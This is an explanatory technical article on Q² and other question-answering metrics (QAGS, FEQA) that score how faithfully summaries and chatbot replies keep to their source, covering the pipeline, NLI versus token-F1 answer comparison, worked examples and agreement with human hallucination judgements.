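# Q² and other question-answering metrics of faithfulness, and how well they agree with human judgements of hallucination

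## Faithfulness to a source, and the idea of testing it with questions

Q² is an automatic metric that estimates how well a machine-written text keeps to its source, such as an article that a program has summarised or the Wikipedia passage on which a chatbot bases its reply. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the metric for dialogue. It generates questions about the text, looks for the answers in the source, and scores the text by how well the answers match. The idea came from research on summaries, where two groups had published metrics of this kind in 2020. These are commonly called QG-QA metrics, for question generation and question answering. They appeal to developers who want to score thousands of outputs, because having people compare each text with its source is slow and costly.

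### What counts as faithful

A text is faithful to its source, or factually consistent with it, if the source supports all the factual content of the text. *TRUE* (2022), which compares metrics of factual consistency on 11 datasets, applies this rule strictly. The rule doesn't cover opinions and small talk, since they convey no facts to check. Faithfulness depends only on the source, not on whether the text is true in the world.

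A hallucination is content that the source does not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) exclude paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source. They divide hallucinations into intrinsic errors, which distort what the source says, and extrinsic errors, which add something the source does not contain. In one of their examples, an article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and will probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One summarisation system wrote about "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but never says that he held it. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

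A third summary of the same article mentioned the "2016 London mayoral election". The election did take place in 2016, but the article never gives the year, so the detail is true but unfaithful to the article.

True additions of this sort were rare. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a single-sentence summary. More than 70% of the summaries from each of four systems contained a hallucination. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63 to 72% of each system's summaries and intrinsic errors in 17 to 20%. Even for the best system, over 90% of the hallucinations were false as well as unsupported. The summaries by BBC journalists contained hallucinations in 77% of cases because XSum's makers took the opening sentence of each article as the summary and kept the rest as the source, so a name or date that appeared only in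 the opening sentence had no support in the source. Current systems err far less. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put the hallucination rate for GPT-5 at about 6% of summary sentences.

Researchers disagree about whether to accept additions that are true but not supported by the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept them when they improve a summary, since people also draw on what they know when they summarise. *TRUE* rejects them because judging whether a statement is true of the world depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs. The strict rule also suits an automatic metric, which then needs only the source and the generated text.

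Some claims follow from the source only with outside knowledge, so readers can disagree about whether they are faithful. One article that Ding and colleagues used says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Anyone who follows golf reads these as the same fact, but other readers need to look it up. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate class, which on average made up about 9% of the sentences that models generated. Whether a metric scores these sentences correctly depends on what the reader is assumed to know.

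Definitions of hallucination have also shifted as language models moved from specific tasks to open-ended generation, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes. In *HalluLens* (2025), for example, an extrinsic hallucination is one that departs from the model's training data. A QG-QA metric has no access to training data, so only the older sense of hallucination, relative to a source, applies to it.

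### Why shared words are a poor test

For years the standard way to score a summary was to count the words it shares with a reference, a human-written summary of the same article. The best-known score of this type is ROUGE-N. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) defines the basic version as the share of the reference's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in the generated summary.

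Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, illustrate the problem by comparing "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with a version that adds "not" after "am". If the first sentence is the reference, ROUGE-1 is 100% because all seven of its words recur in the second, and ROUGE-2 is 83% because five of its six word pairs do. The sentences contradict each other, but ROUGE gives "not" the same weight as each of the other seven words.

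Another problem with comparing a summary to a reference is that the reference may itself be unfaithful. The journalist's summary of the Goldsmith article also contained "2016", so a system that added the year would gain ROUGE points for a hallucination. In the XSum study by Maynez and colleagues, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of only 0.197 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would mean an identical ordering.

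### The components

QG-QA metrics use a chain of language models instead of counting words, and each model does a task that researchers had already studied in its own right.

Question generation turns a statement into a question with a known answer. The model receives a text with one phrase marked and outputs a question that the phrase answers. In an example from *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), the input is "Sally was born in 1958" with the year marked, and the output is "When was Sally born?" Training data are easy to find because developers can use any collection of questions and answers by swapping the input and output.

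In extractive question answering, a model receives a question and a passage, and picks out the span of the passage that answers the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) made this a standard task with 107,785 question-answer pairs on Wikipedia articles. For example, if the passage is about the weather and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", the model should pick out "gravity".

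Every question in that dataset had an answer in its passage, so a model could do well by picking whichever span looked most related to the question. Such a model is unreliable for checking faithfulness, because a question about an invented fact in a summary has no answer in the source. A model that always answers will return something irrelevant or, worse, something that happens to match the invented fact. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, addressed this by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowd workers wrote each question to fit the passage's topic and to have a tempting wrong answer in the passage. For example, one passage mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. Models for SQuAD 2.0 estimate the probability that a question has no answer, and abstain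 when it passes a threshold. When SQuAD 2.0 was released, a type of model that scored 86% on the original dataset scored 66% on the new one.

The metric then has to compare two answers, and the simplest way is token F1, which *SQuAD* introduced for grading its own contestants. It treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and ignores punctuation and articles. Suppose the answer from the generated text has *m* words, the answer from the source has *n*, and they share *s*. Precision is the shared fraction of the text's answer, recall is the shared fraction of the source's answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

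$$P=\frac{s}{m},\qquad R=\frac{s}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2s}{m+n}$$

If the text's answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the source's answer is "monsoon trough", then *m* is 4, *n* is 2 and *s* is 2. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

Natural language inference, or NLI, offers a comparison by meaning. An NLI model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 labelled pairs by showing crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asking for three new captions. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples:

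- "There are animals outdoors" must be true if the caption is, so the label is entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true, so the label is contradiction.

These labels resemble the two types of error. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a survey by Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), defines an intrinsic error as a statement that the source contradicts and an extrinsic error as one to which the source is neutral. The match is loose because the Goldsmith article does not contradict the claim that Khan had once been mayor, which would make that error extrinsic under the survey's definition.

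The main alternative to the QG-QA approach is end-to-end NLI, which skips the questions and predicts one label, with the whole source as the premise and the whole generated text as the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues note that most NLI datasets have premises of one or a few sentences, while a news article is much longer. A single label also doesn't show which detail is wrong.

### QAGS

The metric of Wang and colleagues is QAGS, for Question Answering and Generation for Summarization. It starts from a definition. Let *X* be the source and *Y* the summary. The consistency of *Y* with *X* is

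$$\mathbb{E}_{Q\sim p(Q\mid Y)}\Big[D\big(p(A\mid Q,X),\;p(A\mid Q,Y)\big)\Big]$$

Here *p*(*Q* | *Y*) is a probability distribution over questions about the summary. *p*(*A* | *Q*, *X*) is the distribution over answers to *Q* when the answerer reads the source, and *p*(*A* | *Q*, *Y*) is the same when the answerer reads the summary. *D* measures how similar these two answer distributions are, and 𝔼 is the expected value, an average over all questions weighted by their probability. Consistency is therefore the expected similarity between answers based on the source and answers based on the summary, for questions about the summary.

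QAGS draws its questions from the summary to test whether the source supports the summary's claims, whereas earlier metrics drew them from the source or a reference to test whether the summary covers the important points. A summary that leaves out nearly everything can therefore get a perfect QAGS score, and so can one that copies the source word for word. Wang and colleagues accept this and recommend using QAGS alongside measures of other qualities.

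Averaging over all possible questions is impossible, so QAGS approximates the average with a limited set. It takes ten names and noun phrases from the summary as candidate answers and generates ten questions for each. It discards duplicates, very short questions and any question that the question-answering model cannot answer from the summary, then keeps the 20 most probable of the rest. The question-answering model, a BERT language model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, gives its single best answer to each question from the source and from the summary. QAGS compares the two answers using token F1 as *D*, and its score is the mean over the questions.

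One of the paper's examples is a news report of a stabbing in London and a summary that garbles it. The answers below are from the paper, and the last column gives the token F1 scores calculated from them.

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
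| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

The mean of these four scores is 0.38, which is low, as it should be for a bad summary, and the table shows where the summary goes wrong. It also shows that the comparison is crude, because an answer naming the wrong man gets half marks when he shares the name Khan with the right one.

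To test whether such scores agree with human judgement, Wang and colleagues collected ratings of 235 summaries from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, whose summaries stay close to the article's wording, and 239 from XSum, whose summaries rephrase much more. Three crowd workers judged each summary, marking every sentence as consistent with the article or not. The majority decided each sentence, and the summary's human score was the share of its sentences judged consistent. For XSum, the researchers put the missing opening sentence back into the article, because without it neither the workers nor QAGS could identify which details were errors.

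They then computed the Pearson correlation between each metric and the human scores, scaled so that 100 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 54.5 | 17.5 |
| ROUGE-2 | 17.7 | 9.0 |
| Best word-overlap metric | 29.7 (BLEU-1) | 13.2 (ROUGE-1) |

On CNN/DailyMail the gain is large, and QAGS stayed ahead of the older metrics when the researchers swapped in weaker component models. On XSum, however, a correlation of 17.5 means that QAGS accounts for about 3% of the variation in the human scores. With 239 summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 30, so the lead over ROUGE-1 is weak evidence that QAGS is the better metric there.

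Wang and colleagues also compared QAGS with NLI models on 373 pairs of summary sentences, one consistent with the source and one not. QAGS ranked the consistent sentence higher in 72.1% of the pairs. FactCC, a model built for checking summaries, did so in 70.0%, or about eight fewer pairs, and two general NLI models did so in 64.1% and 67.6%.

Durmus and colleagues proposed a very similar method, FEQA, in parallel. It masks names and noun phrases in a summary sentence, turns each into a question, and averages the token F1 between the masked phrase and the answer found in the source. Its Pearson correlations with the human judgements they collected were 32.0 for CNN/DailyMail and 26.3 for XSum, where none of the other metrics they tried had a significant correlation. The two studies used different summaries and annotators, so their figures do not show which metric is better.

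In a third attempt from the same year, Maynez and colleagues generated questions from their XSum summaries and answered them from the articles. The resulting scores had a rank correlation with faithfulness of only 0.044, compared with 0.431 for an NLI model applied end to end. The researchers suspected that errors accumulate across the steps, and that matching answers are weak evidence when the question is trivial. One summary with hallucinated content said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question generated from it was "What type of mine has collapsed?", and the article gave the matching answer, "coal". So the idea that Q² built on had one strong result, on summaries that stay close to their source, and mixed results on those that do not.

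Honovich and colleagues applied the basic method of QAGS and FEQA to dialogue, where a single reply may mix facts from the source with opinions and chat. They kept a question-answering model that can return "no answer". Their main change was to compare answers mostly with an NLI model instead of token F1.

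## How Q² turns a response into a score

Q² takes a dialogue system's response and the source it should be based on, and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the source supported everything Q² checked. Honovich and colleagues include the dialogue history in their definition of the task, but Q² uses only the response and the source. It doesn't need a human-written reply for comparison. The researchers built it without training a new model, by combining spaCy, a text-analysis library, with three small language models that other developers had already fine-tuned.

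| Step | Tool | Training data | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark candidate answers | spaCy | – | response | names and noun phrases |
| Write questions | T5-base | SQuAD 1.1 | candidate answer and response | five questions per candidate |
| Filter questions | ALBERT-xlarge | SQuAD 2.0 | question and response | an answer that must equal the candidate |
| Find source answers | ALBERT-xlarge | SQuAD 2.0 | question and source | a span of the source, or "no answer" |
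| Compare answers | RoBERTa | SNLI | the question with each answer | entailment, neutral or contradiction |

SQuAD 1.1 is the original SQuAD dataset, and SNLI is Bowman and colleagues' collection of caption pairs. *TRUE* later replaced Q²'s original models with larger ones.

### Writing the questions

spaCy first marks every named entity and noun phrase in the response, and these become the candidate answers. In "coffee is very acidic" the only candidate is "coffee". Verbs and adjectives never become candidates on their own, so Q² can't ask directly how acidic coffee is. Wang and colleagues, whose QAGS picks its candidates in the same way, found it particularly effective at detecting wrong names and noun phrases for this reason, and suggested that more varied candidates might widen the range.

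T5-base then generates questions for each candidate answer. Q² uses the version from Romero's *T5 (base) fine-tuned on SQUAD for QG via AP*, which takes a line of text with the answer first and the context after it. In Romero's sample, the answer "Manuel" and the context "Manuel has created RuPERTa-base with the support of HF-Transformers and Google" produce the question "Who created the RuPERTa-base?" In Q² the context is the response. The generator is not given the source, so an error in the response outside the candidate answer can end up in the question.

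T5 builds a question word by word. Q² takes the top five questions from a beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial questions at each step and ends with a ranked list. Wang and colleagues had chosen beam search for QAGS because a random sample of questions gives a noisy average unless it is very large. Probable questions tend to be better written, so fewer are needed, although the average may then be biased. Honovich and colleagues also tried random sampling to get more variety, but the results were worse.

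Beam search often produces several questions that differ only slightly in wording, as Wang and colleagues found with QAGS. Q² avoids this by keeping, for each candidate answer, only the highest-ranked question that passes the filters below. Honovich and colleagues also tested a variant that used all five questions and saw similar trends, so they reported only the single-question results.

### Filtering them

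A generated question may be garbled, or may have a different answer from the one intended. To catch such questions, Q² runs the question-answering model on the response itself and discards the question unless the model's answer is identical to the candidate answer. Suppose a response says that a band formed in LA, and the generator receives "LA" but writes "Who formed in LA?" The model answers with the band's name, which doesn't match "LA", so Q² discards the question.

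Honovich and colleagues credit this check to Wang and colleagues, whose preprint describes a looser version that kept a question if the model found any answer to it in the summary. Q²'s stricter test removes more bad questions, but it can also remove good ones, for instance when the candidate is "French fashion company" and the model returns only "fashion company".

Q² also tries to filter out opinions and small talk by dropping any question that has "I" or "you" as its subject or contains "my" or "your". For the response "I love gardening", it would drop the question "What do I love?" This is a crude proxy for opinion. The filter removes "Where can you see the Eiffel Tower?", which asks about a fact, and can let through an opinion without a pronoun, such as "purple is the prettiest color". Honovich and colleagues switched the filter off when they used Q² to check whether a chatbot contradicts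 its own persona, because statements about "I" are then the facts to check.

Pronouns that refer to earlier turns cause a different problem. One response in the paper reads "he won an album of his own in 2015", and nothing in it identifies "he". Responses like this often produce poor questions that fail the filters. In preliminary experiments, the researchers added a step to resolve such pronouns, and more responses then had at least one usable question, but the published version doesn't include this step.

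In the paper's main test, 600 responses yielded only 1,345 questions after filtering, or a little over two each. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of questions in QAGS from 20 to five, its correlation with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail fell from 54.5 to 41.6. A chatbot's reply is shorter than a news summary and usually contains fewer facts, so it needs fewer questions. But when a response has only two questions, one bad one can move the score by half.

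### Answering from the source

For each surviving question, ALBERT-xlarge looks for an answer in the source. The model gives every position in the text a probability of being the start of the answer and a probability of being its end. The score of a span from position *i* to position *j* is

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\log p_{\text{start}}(i)+\log p_{\text{end}}(j)$$

Position 0 is a special marker in front of the text, and score(0, 0) is the score for "no answer". In the simplest setting, the model returns "no answer" when this score is higher than the score of every real span.

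The model does not always choose correctly. ktrapeznikov's model card, *albert-xlarge-v2-squad-v2*, reports results on the 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0. The model correctly abstained on 88.1% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly answered the rest. On the answerable questions, it returned exactly the expected words 80.7% of the time, with an average token F1 of 86.8. People wrote those questions, and the model could well do worse on machine-written questions about chatbot replies.

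A wrong answer from the question-answering model does more harm when the response's error is in the question than when it is in the candidate answer. One response in the paper's dataset claims that Madonna was born in 1968 and raised in New York City. According to the source, she grew up in Michigan and moved to New York City in 1978, and it gives no birth date. If the question is "When was she born?", the model should abstain, and the score is 0. If it answers "1978" instead, the score should still be 0, because the candidate answer is 1968. Even a bad source answer is likely to expose an error in the candidate answer. When the error is in the question, as in the coffee case below, a failure to abstain can turn a hallucination into a perfect match.

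### Comparing the two answers

Q² now has a candidate answer and a source answer for each question. If they match word for word, the score is 1, and if there is no source answer, it is 0. All other pairs go to the NLI model, with the source answer in the premise and the candidate answer in the hypothesis. Writing *c* for the candidate answer, *a* for the source answer and *q* for the question, the full rule is

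$$s(q)=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } c \text{ and } a \text{ are identical}\\
0 & \text{if the model finds no answer in the source}\\
1 & \text{if the NLI label is entailment}\\
0 & \text{if the NLI label is contradiction}\\
F_1(c,a) & \text{if the NLI label is neutral}
\end{cases}$$

Q² falls back on token F1 when the NLI model labels a pair neutral. The rule uses only the label, so a pair that the model barely classifies as entailment scores the same as a clear case of entailment.

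Q² puts the question in front of each answer before giving the pair to the model. In the paper's example, the premise is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" and the hypothesis is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? LA". Honovich and colleagues say that this gives the model context. Without the question, "LA" could stand for Louisiana, and it is unclear what it would mean for one bare name to entail another.

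Contradiction depends on the question even more. "Red" and "blue" contradict each other as answers to "What colour is the front door?" but not as answers to "Which colour is in the French flag?", where both are correct. The two sentences in an SNLI pair describe the same photographed scene, and the shared question in Q² similarly gives the two answers a common subject. The input still differs from the captions in the training data because it is a question followed by a fragment.

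The direction of the comparison also matters. If the source answer is "French fashion company" and the candidate is "fashion company", the source answer entails the candidate and the score is 1. This is right because the response claims less than the source does. If the answers are swapped, the response adds "French" without support. A good NLI model would label this pair neutral, and the score would then be the token F1 of 0.8, a very light penalty for an unsupported detail.

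*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) presents CAP, a metric that grades answers to open questions against a known correct answer. Like Q², CAP gives the NLI model each answer together with its question, but it runs the model in both directions, which suits its purpose because an answer can be incomplete as well as wrong. Q² only checks whether the source supports the response, so one direction is enough. CAP's developers tried three NLI models and chose the one that separated contradictions most sharply from the other labels. That property would also be valuable in Q², where a wrong answer gets no credit if the model labels it a contradiction, but gets credit for shared words if the model labels it neutral.

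### Averaging

The score of a response is the mean over its *N* surviving questions:

$$Q^2(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(q_i)$$

A dialogue system's score is the mean of its response scores, so each response counts equally, however many questions it produced. If one response has a single question that scores 0 and another has four that all score 1, the system gets 0.5, whereas an average over all five questions would be 0.8.

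An invented example shows the whole calculation. Suppose the source reads: "Maison Verel is a French fashion company founded in 1969. It opened its first American shop in Los Angeles." The chatbot replies: "I love their clothes! Maison Verel is an American fashion company founded in 1969. Its first American shop was in LA, and its logo is a swan." The reply's first sentence produces only the question "What do I love?", which the pronoun filter removes. Assume four questions remain after filtering, and the NLI model gives the labels in the table.

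| Question | Candidate answer | Source answer | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Maison Verel founded? | 1969 | 1969 | exact match | 1 |
| Where was its first American shop? | LA | Los Angeles | entailment | 1 |
| What is Maison Verel? | American fashion company | French fashion company | contradiction | 0 |
| What is its logo? | a swan | no answer | no answer | 0 |

$$Q^2(r)=\frac{1+1+0+0}{4}=0.5$$

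Q² gives a zero to both types of hallucination here, the intrinsic error about the nationality and the extrinsic one about the swan.

The result depends on the assumed labels. If the NLI model labelled "LA" and "Los Angeles" neutral, token F1 would be 0 for that pair and the response would score 0.25. If it labelled the two nationalities neutral instead, the response would score 0.67. Token F1 without NLI would produce both errors.

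The authors' code repository, orhonovich's *q-squared*, splits the calculation between two scripts. The first, run_pipeline.py, generates and filters the questions, answers them, computes a score with token F1 alone, and saves the questions and answers to a file. The second, run_nli.py, reads that file and adds the scores that use NLI. Q² (NLI) and Q² (F1) therefore use the same questions and answers, and any difference between their scores comes from how the answers are compared.

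### When no question survives

Q² has no usable question for some responses, around 6 to 8% of those chosen for the main test and about 20% of a random sample. In these cases, it applies end-to-end NLI with the same RoBERTa model and scores the response 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral.

Many of these responses are small talk. "I love coffee too!" makes no claim about the source, so it isn't unfaithful, but a neutral label gives it 0.5. *TRUE* points out that NLI models consider all of the text, including opinions. The fallback would also give 0.5 to an invented fact that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a question about that fact had survived filtering and the question-answering model had given no answer, the score would have been 0.

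The paper is inconsistent about which text is the premise. Honovich and colleagues describe the algorithm with the response as the premise and the source as the hypothesis. They reverse these roles when they describe end-to-end NLI as a rival method, yet they say the fallback uses exactly the same settings as that method.

The AllenNLP library supplied the NLI model, and its *textual_entailment* documentation defines the premise as the text assumed to be true and the hypothesis as a sentence that may follow from it. By that definition, the source should be the premise. The table shows the difference for an invented source, "Pandas eat bamboo and live in China", assuming the model makes no mistakes.

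| Response | Score with the source as premise | Score with the response as premise |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas eat bamboo. | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pandas eat bamboo, live in China and sleep standing up. | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pandas never eat bamboo. | 0 | 0 |

If the response is the premise, the model checks whether the response covers the source. A short faithful reply then loses half a point, while a reply that repeats the source and adds an invention gets the full score. Only contradictions score the same whichever text is the premise.

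The README in orhonovich's repository also makes the response the premise, as the paper's description of the algorithm does. A README can be wrong too, so the code in run_nli.py would settle which order produced the published scores. For Q² itself, the order affects only the minority of responses that have no surviving question. It matters much more for end-to-end NLI as a rival method, because all its scores depend on the order. If the researchers ran end-to-end NLI with the response as the premise, some of the advantage they found for Q² may come from that faulty setup.

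### Coffee, pandas and purple

In the first of three responses that Honovich and colleagues discuss, a chatbot wrote "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." According to the source, coffee is "slightly acidic" and has a stimulating effect. The question generator wrote "What is very acidic?" for the candidate answer "coffee". The question-answering model found no answer in the source, so the question scored 0.

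The candidate answer was correct in this case, and the mistake was in the question. The comparison step could not have caught it, because both answers are to the same question, and "coffee" would have matched "Coffee" perfectly. Q² caught the mistake only because the question-answering model distinguished "very" from "slightly" and returned no answer. If it had answered "coffee", the question would have scored 1.

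Other errors in the dataset have the same form. One response says that the symptoms of asthma are "recurring and reversible", but the source describes the "airflow obstruction" as reversible. A question such as "What is recurring and reversible?" again contains the error, and a model that matches words loosely could easily answer "symptoms".

Q² is better suited to the error in the panda response. The source was "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the chatbot wrote that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² took "vulnerable species" as a candidate answer and generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer from the source was "conservation", and the question scored 0. A count of shared words would have given the response credit because "reliant", "vulnerable" and "species" all appear in the source. The two answers share no words, so token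 F1 would also have given a score of 0 if the NLI model had output neutral instead of contradiction.

This case also shows why Honovich and colleagues consider the questions and answers a major advantage of Q². A developer who sees "vulnerable species" next to "conservation" can immediately tell what went wrong.

The third example is a failure of Q² itself. The chatbot wrote "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The source was "Purple is a color intermediate between blue and red", so the response is faithful. One of the two questions that survived the filters was "What is purple?", with the candidate answer "my favorite color". The answer from the source was different, so Q² lowered the response's score because it included an opinion.

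The pronoun filter is meant to prevent this, but it checks for "my" only in the question, and here the word was in the answer. The paper doesn't give the score. If the source answer was "a color intermediate between blue and red" and the other question scored 1, the response would get 0.5 if the NLI model predicted contradiction. If it predicted neutral, token F1 would be 0.22 for the single shared word "color", and the response would get 0.61. A filter that also checked the candidate answer for "my" would have removed the question. Honovich and colleagues suggested a more ambitious remedy for future work: sorting the parts of a response into chat, persona and fact, and checking each against its own source of truth.

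## Comparing two answers by shared words or by entailment

Q² has two versions, which use the same questions and source answers. Q² (NLI), the standard version, scores each pair of answers by the rule given above. Q² (F1) drops the NLI model and scores every pair by its token F1. Honovich and colleagues call it "Q² w/o NLI" and use it to measure what the NLI model contributes.

| Pair of answers | Q² (NLI) | Q² (F1) |
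|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 1 |
| No answer in the source | 0 | 0 |
| Source answer entails candidate | 1 | token F1 |
| The two contradict each other | 0 | token F1 |
| Neutral | token F1 | token F1 |

Q² (NLI) therefore still contains token F1, and if the NLI model labelled every pair neutral, the two versions would give the same scores. They differ only on pairs that the model labels entailment or contradiction. Let *E* and *C* be the sets of questions with those two labels, and let *f*ᵢ be the token F1 for question *i*. For a response with *N* questions, the gap is

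$$Q^2_{\text{NLI}}-Q^2_{F_1}=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\in E}(1-f_i)-\sum_{i\in C}f_i\Big)$$

An entailment label raises the score for a pair of answers from its token F1 value to full credit, and a contradiction label lowers it to zero. In the original dialogue tests, using the NLI model raised average scores, more for faithful responses than for unfaithful ones.

The invented reply about Maison Verel shows both effects.

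| Question | Candidate answer | Source answer | Q² (NLI) | Q² (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Maison Verel founded? | 1969 | 1969 | 1 | 1 |
| Where was its first American shop? | LA | Los Angeles | 1 | 0 |
| What is Maison Verel? | American fashion company | French fashion company | 0 | 0.67 |
| What is its logo? | a swan | no answer | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | | 0.5 | 0.42 |

The two means are close only because token F1's errors partly cancel out. Suppose one chatbot had made only the correct claim about the shop, and another only the false claim about the nationality. Under Q² (F1), the faithful reply would score 0 and the unfaithful one 0.67.

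### Where counting shared words goes wrong

Token F1 gives a score of 0 to two answers that mean the same thing but share no words. Honovich and colleagues chose NLI because of such pairs, for example "US" and "United States", or "a book series" and "a set of novels". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives another pair, "The early Polish state" and "Poland", as a reason for grading answers with a language model instead. Token F1 also gives partial credit to a wrong answer that happens to share words with the right one, as with the two nationalities.

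Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, measured how often token F1 misjudges short answers. They collected over 23,000 human judgements on whether a model's answer to a SQuAD question could replace a human-written reference answer, leaving out exact matches. On their test set, accepting pairs with a token F1 above 0.5 agreed with the raters 76% of the time. The best threshold raised agreement to 83%, compared with 55% for rejecting every pair. Shared words are therefore a useful signal, but relying on them gives the wrong result for about one pair in six even at the best threshold.

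F1 scores between 0 and 1 are also hard to interpret. Bulian and colleagues found a sizeable share of acceptable answers in every score band above 0, so an answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not necessarily twice as good as one with 0.3. Q² still averages these scores as if they were degrees of support.

Token F1 is still used for short answers. *BOS Summary* (2026) applies it to a question-answering dataset after the usual lowercasing and removal of articles and punctuation. This makes "The Beatles" match "beatles", but if the program also deletes decimal points, "1.5 million" and "15 million" become the same answer.

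### Evidence from question answering

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests ROUGE-L, a relative of token F1 that also takes word order into account. Many studies of hallucination in question answering use ROUGE-L to label answers as wrong, typically when they score below 0.3 against a reference answer. Three annotators judged 200 answers from the language model Mistral. ROUGE-L's agreement with their verdicts was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for a language model prompted to grade the answers.

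That gap overstates the problem, because the researchers picked answers on which ROUGE-L and the language model disagreed. On the full datasets, measured against the language model's verdicts, ROUGE-L ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one about 88% of the time for Llama's answers and 83% for Mistral's. It did better than the four other automatic metrics tested, including BERTScore, which compares words by meaning.

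The paper concludes that word-overlap metrics reward fluent but wrong answers. For example, "23 episodes" scores fairly high against the correct "24 episodes". However, the paper's error analysis found that the most frequent mistake was penalising correct answers for being long. "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores badly against the reference "1813". Q² is less exposed to this error because it compares short phrases. The study compares answers with reference answers, not with a source, so it provides evidence about word overlap as a way to compare answers but little evidence about faithfulness.

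### Why the source answer is the premise

Token F1 stays the same when the two answers are swapped, but whether one supports the other can depend on their order, as the pair "French fashion company" and "fashion company" showed. With the source answer as the premise, an NLI model can label a less specific response as entailed without doing the same for a more specific one.

People who grade question-answering systems usually want the opposite tolerance. Bulian and colleagues told their raters to accept an answer that adds relevant information to the reference but not one that leaves out important information. For a question about an acquired condition that causes immunodeficiency, the raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference had only "HIV/AIDS". *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) likewise instructed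 annotators to judge whether an answer keeps the meaning of the reference, regardless of additional details.

A good measure of answer equivalence would not necessarily improve Q², because an additional detail in an answer may be the hallucination that Q² is meant to detect. Bulian and colleagues suggest replacing token F1 with their own trained score in metrics of this kind, but they also noticed that their score generally accepts more specific answers, including details that the context does not support.

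### Hard pairs

The pairs below are difficult for one or both versions of Q². The rain and sea-level examples come from Bulian and colleagues, and the episodes example comes from *The Illusion of Progress*, with the reference answer used as the source answer. The two examples about children adapt a test described below, and the last example is invented.

| Question | Source answer | Candidate answer | Token F1 | Supported? |
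|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besides many sunny days, what is typical of the weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| How many episodes are in the season? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | no |
| How much will sea levels rise? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |
| What are the children not holding? | plants | flowers | 0 | yes |
| What are the children not holding? | flowers | plants | 0 | no |
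| What is Maison Verel? | a French fashion company | a large employer in Lyon | 0 | depends on the rest of the source |

**General and specific terms.** NLI models handle simple cases well. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, took sentences from SNLI, the caption dataset used to train Q²'s NLI model, and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific one. They tested each pair in both directions, one being entailment and the other neutral. A BERT model trained on SNLI correctly labelled 94.4% of the pairs without negation. Q² uses RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and should do about as well on such pairs. The rain example is harder because dropping an adjective usually produces a more general phrase that the original entails, but here "infrequent" is the point of the answer.

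Negation reverses the direction of entailment. Children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers either, but children who are not holding flowers may be holding some other plant. On pairs with "not" in both sentences, the same BERT model was right only 2.2% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. It treated the sentences almost as if "not" were absent. Geiger and colleagues point out that only 38 examples in SNLI have negation in both sentences. Adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples changed almost nothing, but training on examples made for this purpose raised accuracy to 90%.

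Q² puts a question that contains "not" into both the premise and the hypothesis. If RoBERTa makes the same mistake, it will label the flowers-to-plants pair as entailment, and Q² will give an unsupported claim a full point, where token F1 would give it 0.

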